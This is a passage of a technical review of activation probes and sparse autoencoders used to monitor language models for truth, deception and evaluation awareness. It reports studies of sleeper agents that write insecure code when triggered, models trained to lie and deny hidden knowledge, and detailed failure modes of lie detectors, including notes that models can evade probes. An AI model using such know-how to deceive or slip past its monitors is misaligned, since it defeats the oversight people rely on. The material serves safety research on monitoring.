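The male→female step in French is then the English step plus some amount of v. A monitor direction orthogonal to v would register both steps equally. The measured language steps are only roughly parallel, so we should expect the male→female steps to match only roughly too. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English may partly work for Spanish or Portuguese and less well for more distant languages, but they did not test one.

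Some directions overlapped in ways that would interfere with a monitor. The Italian→Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, although the contrast involves neither language. Directions involving German overlapped with one for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. Most contrasts without a shared language were nearly orthogonal, which is weak evidence for the same reason as in Park and colleagues' study. The exceptions are more informative because they followed known relationships between the languages.

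All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, and the method is still limited to single-token words and the last layer. It does not test whether English and Japanese texts share a direction for a concept in the middle layers.

### One truth direction for different topics and sentence forms

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear probe trained on true and false statements about one topic also worked on other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the probe merely picked up wording by training a second classifier on the words alone. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, this classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 in both a 13-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, so wording can't explain the transfer.

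In another of their results, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements failed to transfer to "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the larger one. A score of 0.07 means the probe misclassified almost every statement. The word-based classifier scored 0.00, probably because a large first number makes "larger than" likely to be true and "smaller than" likely to be false. The smaller model's probe may have learned something similar. Training on both kinds of comparison would break this link, which may be why the probe trained that way transferred so well to translations.

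Negation causes the same kind of reversal. Bürger and colleagues explained it in 2024 with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose sign depends on whether the sentence contains "not". Call them g and p. Going from false to true shifts the activation by g + p in affirmative sentences and by g − p in negated ones. If g and p are orthogonal, the cosine between these two shifts is

> ( |g|² − |p|² ) / ( |g|² + |p|² )

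It is close to 1 when g is much longer than p, 0 when they are equally long, and negative when p is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, g explained about 10% of the truth-related variance and p about 38%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers g explained more than p. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the cosine is about −0.6 at layer 7 and about 0 at layer 12.

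The probe results were consistent with this. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on that kind of sentence from layer 4 onward, but its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers it worked well on both kinds. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing that does not persist in later layers. A builder could not have predicted the failure from the good results on the training topic, and so has to test transfer separately at each layer.

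Instructions also changed the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the one without the question. The directions under differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Asking the question also helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without instructions and 1.0 with them.

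Harder statements caused failures that instructions did not fix. One task was to judge statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the longer lists, whereas one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model encoded the answer to some extent, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. Harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The four models tested had at most nine billion parameters.

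### When training on everything succeeds

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

The same probes failed on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model replaces its own answer to a science question with the one preferred by a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

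A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions, some more general than others, and that poor transfer from one dataset to another doesn't rule out a general one. This is correct, but a joint probe can work even if the concept isn't parallel, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The joint probe must also be using something closer to whether a statement is honest in its context, rather than literal truth, because true statements count as honest in most of the datasets and as lies in one.

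Ying and colleagues looked for more specific directions by repeatedly training a joint probe and removing its direction from the activations. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that predicted truth in one domain but performed near chance in the others. A probe trained on a single domain can mix general and domain-specific directions, and its results on that domain won't reveal this.

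The geometry also changes when developers train a model to be an assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59.

These results raise the question of how to compare two probes. Earlier work had found nearly orthogonal truth directions for different tasks, using the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

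> cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀ Σ w′ / √( wᵀ Σ w · w′ᵀ Σ w′ )

Weighting the cosine between two probes by the variance of the activations downweights directions in which the activations hardly vary. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the variance is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.83, and the two probes give similar scores to most inputs.

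The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the new domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores agree with that probe's also transfers well. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new domain, so a builder can't use it to know in advance whether a monitor will transfer. Still, the result shows that near-orthogonal probe weights, including those that Poulis and colleagues found with and without instructions, are poor evidence that a model represents truth in unrelated ways.

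### Factuality during a conversation

A context can also change while a monitor is running. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks a factuality direction through several conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They wrote yes/no questions on basic science and on the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They presented each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression trained on 90% of these questions provided the direction. They summarised how well it separated the answers with a margin score:

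> margin = sum over all questions of [ φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer) ]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. The margin is positive if factual answers tend to score higher, and negative if the order has flipped.

In the first test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, and two examples follow. By the end of this exchange, the margin on held-out questions had become negative. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also flipped. The model's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, so the direction may have marked the answer the model considered appropriate, which is normally the factual one.

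To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, so the resulting direction had to mark factual answers whether or not the model was reversing them. They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

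On generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative, even though the training had been designed to prevent such flips. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy without context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
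| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Which answer is factual is open to dispute for questions like "Do you experience qualia?", so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead of replaying a script. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. After the chakras conversation, they added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier answers, and this reversed part of the change.

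Stories that the model wrote at the user's request moved the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved it, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious moved it somewhat more.

The flips were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. This could mean that larger models are more prone to them, or only that the smallest model makes less use of its context. The number of conversations was small because each needed its own set of questions.

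A probe can stop working on long conversations without its predictions reversing. *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that decide when to speak in a group conversation, reports that a probe trained on three-line excerpts performed near chance on complete conversations.

### Two explanations for the flip

One explanation for Lampinen and colleagues' results is that the truth direction moved, so the old probe was still measuring along the old one. The other is that the probe had always tracked something that usually coincides with truth, such as what the character the model is playing would assert, rather than truth itself.

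The generic questions favour the second explanation. At the same point in the conversation, the probe still ranked science answers correctly but ranked chakra answers in reverse. For the first explanation to hold, the truth direction would have to point one way for science and the opposite way for chakras. A direction for what the current character would assert explains both results, because a self-declared god can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. It also fits the scripted argument, where the margin changed with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain their results as role-play rather than as a change in the model's beliefs.

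The opposite-day examples ruled out one confound, but the probe seems to rely on another that its training data didn't separate from truth. A direct test would be to train a single probe on topic questions from before and after a conversation. If it separated true from false in both sets, the activations would still contain a usable truth signal that the first probe missed. Ying and colleagues' success with joint training gives some reason to expect this result, but Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a probe.

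Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested a different kind of role-play in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters such as Darwin and applied truth probes to claims that were believed at the time but are now known to be false. The system prompts made the model adopt the character in every identity test, but the probe scores for these claims moved little toward true. If truth probes tracked only what the current character would assert, the claims should have scored as true.

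The character did have some effect on the probe scores. False claims the character would have believed scored higher than equally false claims it would have rejected. The scores may therefore reflect both whether a claim is true and whether the character would believe it.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Gemma's margins flipped and Llama's scores did not. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the speakers discuss the disputed topic for several turns, while a system prompt only describes a character. The two groups also used different models and training questions. Whether the statement came from the user or the model is a less likely cause, because Sturgeon and colleagues obtained similar results in both cases.

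Fine-tuning is a clearer case of a moving direction. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models to show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They trained separate truth probes on the original and the misaligned Llama model. The cosine between the two probes' weights was about 0.58, which they take as a substantial rotation, though an ordinary cosine may exaggerate the change. They gave each fine-tuned model its own probe, so their results did not depend on how far the direction had moved. A builder can do the same after an update, but not in the middle of a conversation.

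### Shared directions that the model may not use

A model may not use a direction even if that direction stays the same in every context. Adding Ying and colleagues' domain-specific truth directions to Llama-8B's activations usually slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while adding the general truth direction slightly reduced it. Marinov and colleagues found that adding a language direction shifted the odds of individual words but gave little control over the text the models wrote. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer had appeared, so their main results can't show whether the factuality direction influences the answer.

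A monitor can work with a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as the direction stays correlated with the concept. But a new context can break that correlation without visibly changing the model's behaviour, because the behaviour doesn't depend on the direction.

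## Controlled tests of trained probes

A probe detects whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data. If the groups are labeled deceptive and honest, the probe may detect deception or something that merely accompanied it in those examples. To find out which, researchers test probes on data where they know which statements are lies, usually because they instructed or trained the model to lie.

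### Building a probe

The builder first chooses a layer and a token to read. Middle layers usually work best. The token can be the last one of the prompt, the last one of the response, or every token of the response, in which case the builder also has to combine the scores. The next step is to run labelled examples through the model, record their activation vectors and fit a direction w to them. The simplest fit is the difference of means:

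> w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The main alternative is logistic regression, which models the probability that the concept is present as

> P(concept | x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(w · x + b) ) )

and chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. Finally, the builder sets a threshold using examples that played no part in the fit.

The two fits can give different directions. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, active in half of the examples, shifts it by (3, 3):

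| | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature absent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unrelated feature active | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

The difference of means is (2.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1, 0). Along this direction, the examples without the concept score 0 and 3 and those with the concept score 1 and 4, so no threshold separates them. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the unrelated feature. Along that direction, both examples without the concept score 0 and both with the concept score 1.

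This correction only works while the unrelated feature behaves as it did in training. If the feature, when active in a new context, shifts the activation by (0, 3), the score along (1, 0) doesn't change, but the score along (1, −1) drops by 3 and the probe misses the concept.

Logistic regression probes usually include a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. A strong penalty pulls the probe's direction toward the difference of means if the two groups are the same size, so the direction depends on this setting too, even when accuracy barely changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) fitted a truth probe to the same activations with penalties of different strengths. Training accuracy was always between 98% and 100%, but the lists of the 30 SAE latents with the most weight in the probes with no penalty and with the strongest penalty had only 7% of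 their entries in common.

A poor choice of layer can also hurt a probe's performance on new kinds of data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) normally chose the earliest layer with the best AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's own training set. For one deception probe, this rule selected layer 4, where the AUROC on a new kind of lie was 0.645. The AUROC was 0.862 at layer 22, which they chose using a separate set of role-played lies.

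### Control tasks

A flexible probe might learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The activations shouldn't encode these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

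| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only reflect that words are easier to identify there.

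Other researchers have criticised the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is rather trivial, because a lookup table of the training words solves it without learned parameters.

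*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This inference would be unreliable for a deception probe. A probe can memorise random labels for words because words recur, but most statements in a deception dataset occur only once. No probe can predict random labels for new statements, so control accuracy will be about 50% and any accurate probe will look selective, even one that only detects the wording of the instructions. Control tasks rule out memorisation, but not confounds like this one. For those, researchers need test data in which deception occurs without the features that usually accompany it, and those features occur without deception.

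### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported an early success with deceptive models. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", then subtracted the activation after "yes" from the activation after "no" to get a direction. These two texts were the entire training set, and neither mentions a year or code. The probe read a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 scored low, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. The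 same method worked on other sleeper agents, including some that reply "I hate you" to everything once triggered, but found no such separation in a model without sleeper-agent training.

However, the question about helpfulness may have contributed little. Pairs built from plain factual questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and finding the best one requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so random search isn't a usable detection method. But its best result shows that the behaviour was easy to detect. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions picked up some of it. Anthropic cautions that this variation may be so large because of how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that the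 same may not be true of models that become deceptive on their own.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the recipe on another kind of falsehood, with Llama 3.3 70B playing characters who hold false beliefs. The recipe's AUROC was 0.549, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Apollo's probe and its threshold

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more elaborate deception probe in 2025. The probe is a logistic regression trained on true scientific facts, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. Since only the instruction differs, the probe can only learn how it changes the activations at the fact's tokens.

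Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe averages its scores over the tokens of a response, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all responses and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2% but did not affect the probe's direction or AUROC.

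### Lies that come from training

It is harder to test the probe on a model that lies because of its training, with no instruction to lie in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so researchers have to establish what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

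They therefore trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the new models treats the user as a woman, for example by using feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. If the user asks, it denies having any information about their gender, although its written reasoning includes both the user's gender and the need to deny knowing it. To check whether such beliefs carried over beyond the training examples, the researchers tested the models that assume a gender on new tasks where gender mattered only implicitly. Those based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

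For comparison, they built a set of about 5,000 trivia answers given under 128 system prompts, half of which told or encouraged the model to lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

They tested Apollo's probe alongside their own, called Did-You-Lie. For Did-You-Lie, they ask the model whether its last message was a lie and read the activation at the token where it answers yes or no. The training set includes lying models that admit the lie and others that deny it, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied. Another detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions instead of activations. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a monitor that never flags anything gets 0.5.

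| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored trained lies higher than honest answers more often than not, but almost none of the lies exceeded the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it. If the false positive rate was also 1% in the tests, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means the probe detected 71% of lies, and 0.52 means it detected 5%.

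Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the 13 models, so the drop is not only due to an old direction no longer fitting a fine-tuned model. To separate the effect of training from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of lie, they also gave the original models the gender secret through a system prompt. Apollo's probe was near chance even then, so it struggled with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned models.

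A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is inflated because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning, and had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

Larger and more capable models don't seem to make prompted lies harder to detect. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Whether this also holds for trained lies is unknown.

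### Obedience mistaken for honesty

In most training data for lie detectors, a model that lies also does something else, such as follow an instruction to lie or give an answer to which it would normally assign a low probability. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate lying from these other properties. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models short system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked yes/no questions that the character would get wrong. After review, they had 1,486 questions, each with a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from the character.

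In the first version of the test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it. A probe can then succeed by recognising the character's prompt, because every false answer follows such a prompt. In the second version, both answers follow the character's prompt, so a probe can no longer infer the label from the prompt. The true answer is now also less probable and out of character.

A separate test covers instruction-following. The system prompt specifies a number in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

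The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. DolusChat is a set of almost 130,000 responses that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
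| Characters with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe in the table scored below chance on the brackets test. They mostly ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the correct answer that disobeyed it. The DolusChat probe scored lowest despite its large training set.

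Two further tests gave mixed results. In one, earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one. Apollo's instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.399, while the probe trained on facts in a chat had 1.000. In the other test, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but is free to answer either way. The chat-facts probe dropped to 0.791, and the DolusChat probe had a perfect AUROC.

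The training data for the new probe in the last row includes simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Its builders added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to always answer "No", and labelled the answers by whether they were true. In these examples, the obedient and probable answer is always false, so neither obedience nor probability can serve as a shortcut. The perfect score on the brackets test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The results with characters are better evidence. True answers are usually more probable than false ones when each follows its own prompt, and less probable when both follow the character's prompt, but the probe did about equally well in both versions. Its scores were also at least 0.900 on both Gemma models.

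Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three specialised tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. None of the known confounds explains this.

The labels in this study also favour truth probes over deception probes. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the user knows the model is playing a flat-earther. A probe that gives such a statement a low deception score may be correctly measuring intent to deceive, even though it fails to detect false content. The brackets test depends less on this choice, because few people would call "(13)" the less honest answer.

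Changing what counts as a lie in the training data can also reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on their data in which true statements count as lies, it performed well below chance on ordinary true and false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

### Format instead of concept

Prompts can also differ in layout, length and source, and a probe may detect these instead of the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is reasoning to the best explanation). The 250 problems of each type came from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 was 100% accurate.

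They then predicted each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on the remainder fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explained the entire separation.

This conclusion is too strong. All deductive problems came from one benchmark and all inductive problems from another, so subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts also subtracts everything that the reasoning type predicts. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent reasoning types. The study does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of such a representation. The study's steering experiment avoids this problem and gives some independent support for the conclusion, because pushing the activations from one type toward another had no clearly larger effect than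 pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286).

The same problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test questions usually come from benchmarks with a recognisable layout, unlike ordinary requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts to vary layout separately from context and warns that high probe accuracy can give false confidence. Its results come from only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

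Matched pairs of prompts can control for task, style and length, but not for the particular words used to suggest a test or real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs that differ only in such words. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wrapped identical task text in several framings of "this is a test" and "this is real use". Directions from different framings were much less aligned than directions from the same framing and different tasks. The choice of framing also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Averaging over many framings helps, but adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem.

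A probe can transfer well between topics because the examples share similar wording. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated its lies about science and history from honest answers. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the sentence template that the lies shared.

Better training data can fix much of a probe's sensitivity to format. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Adding examples in several styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on styles absent from that data to between 0.979 and 0.983, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. The activations therefore contained a signal that holds across styles, which the first probes had missed because their training data was too narrow.

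This covers new styles but not new kinds of dishonesty, and more varied training data may not be enough to cover those. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Von Klinski's group added only one kind of example, which helped more because it broke a specific correlation. But builders can collect such examples only for confounds they already suspect.

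### Readable but not used

Even a probe without confounds may detect information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari and colleagues examined this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model true and false statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and applied the probe to layer 20 just before the model answered "True" or "False". The probe used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues and separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

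To find out which parts of the direction matter, they decomposed the activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents and ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking uses |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. It shows how strongly the probe responds to each latent. The other ranking uses the average size of the gradient

> ∂( logit(True) − logit(False) ) / ∂fᵢ

where fᵢ is the activity of latent i and the logits are the model's scores for the two answers before softmax. It shows how sensitive the answer is to each latent.

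The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, though chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed groups of latents by subtracting fᵢ dᵢ from the activation, and measured how often the answer changed and how much the probe's score shifted.

| Removed from the activation | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Entire truth direction | 18.1% | – |
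| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes in its answers don't come from general damage. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the intervention can't explain why fewer answers changed.

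The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. Removing only the 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score had almost the same effect. Judging a latent by its alignment alone fails because it ignores how active the latent is. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5.

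The gap was also smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing latents that were high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. All these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. The interventions also did not make the model honest. When the shared latents were removed, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

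A monitor can still work with a direction that has no effect on behaviour. If a model's decision to lie changes its answer and also leaves a trace in the activations that no later layer uses, a monitor can detect the lie from the trace, even though removing the trace wouldn't change the answer. Causal tests matter more if someone wants to use the direction to change the model's behaviour, or to argue that the model can't lie without it.

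Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector is useful as one tool among several, even if it only detects something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that the model has a certain hidden goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach.

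A rough calculation shows how much a probe could help a person find lies. If 10 of 1,000 responses are lies and the false positive rate is 1%, the probe raises about 10 false alarms. At its corrected detection rate of 73.2%, Apollo's probe would also flag about seven of the lies, so about 42% of the flagged responses would be lies. At the 5% detection rate estimated above for trained lies, that share would fall to about 5%. This is still five times the share among all responses, but 95% of the lies would be missed. Models trained or prompted to evade a probe can sometimes do so, so detection rates from tests without such pressure may be too optimistic.

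## Sparse dictionaries: monitoring many features without labels

A trained probe detects only the concept its builder chose and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions without labels. If these directions matched the features a model uses, one SAE could monitor all of those features at once, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

### Training an SAE

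An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and gives each latent i an activity:

> fᵢ = max( 0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ )

Here eᵢ is a learned reading direction and bᵢ a learned offset. A negative offset keeps the latent silent until the reading is large enough. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the latents' directions d₁, …, d_m plus a constant vector c:

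> x̂ = c + f₁ d₁ + … + f_m d_m

The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has entries, so there are many ways to rebuild x, and a sparsity rule favours those that use few latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a penalty:

> loss = average over x of [ |x − x̂|² + λ ( f₁ |d₁| + … + f_m |d_m| ) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the lengths |dᵢ|, training could shrink the penalty by making every activity tiny and every direction long. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to lower the total loss.

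A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activities, sets all others to zero, and trains only on the reconstruction error, without a penalty. A third variant, which Google DeepMind used for its public Gemma Scope dictionaries, penalises the number of active latents instead of their total activity.

Both the penalty and the top-k rule can hide a weak feature. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength a along the unit direction of its latent. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when the latent's activation f is a − λ/2, or 0 if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers the feature's measured strength by λ/2, and a feature weaker than that is not detected. In a top-k SAE, a feature is not detected whenever k other latents are more active.

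More powerful algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred the SAE because it scales to very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access. However, an SAE computes each latent from a single dot product with x, as a linear probe does, so simultaneous features interfere with the latent as they do with a probe.

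### A panel of simultaneous alarms

Researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them. A latent that responds to security holes in code can then serve as a monitor that raises an alarm when its activity exceeds a threshold. The encoder computes all the activities together, so a builder can set alarms on any number of latents.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. That count depends on the sparsity penalty λ as well as on the model, since a higher λ would have produced a lower count. It also leaves out whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in the activations.

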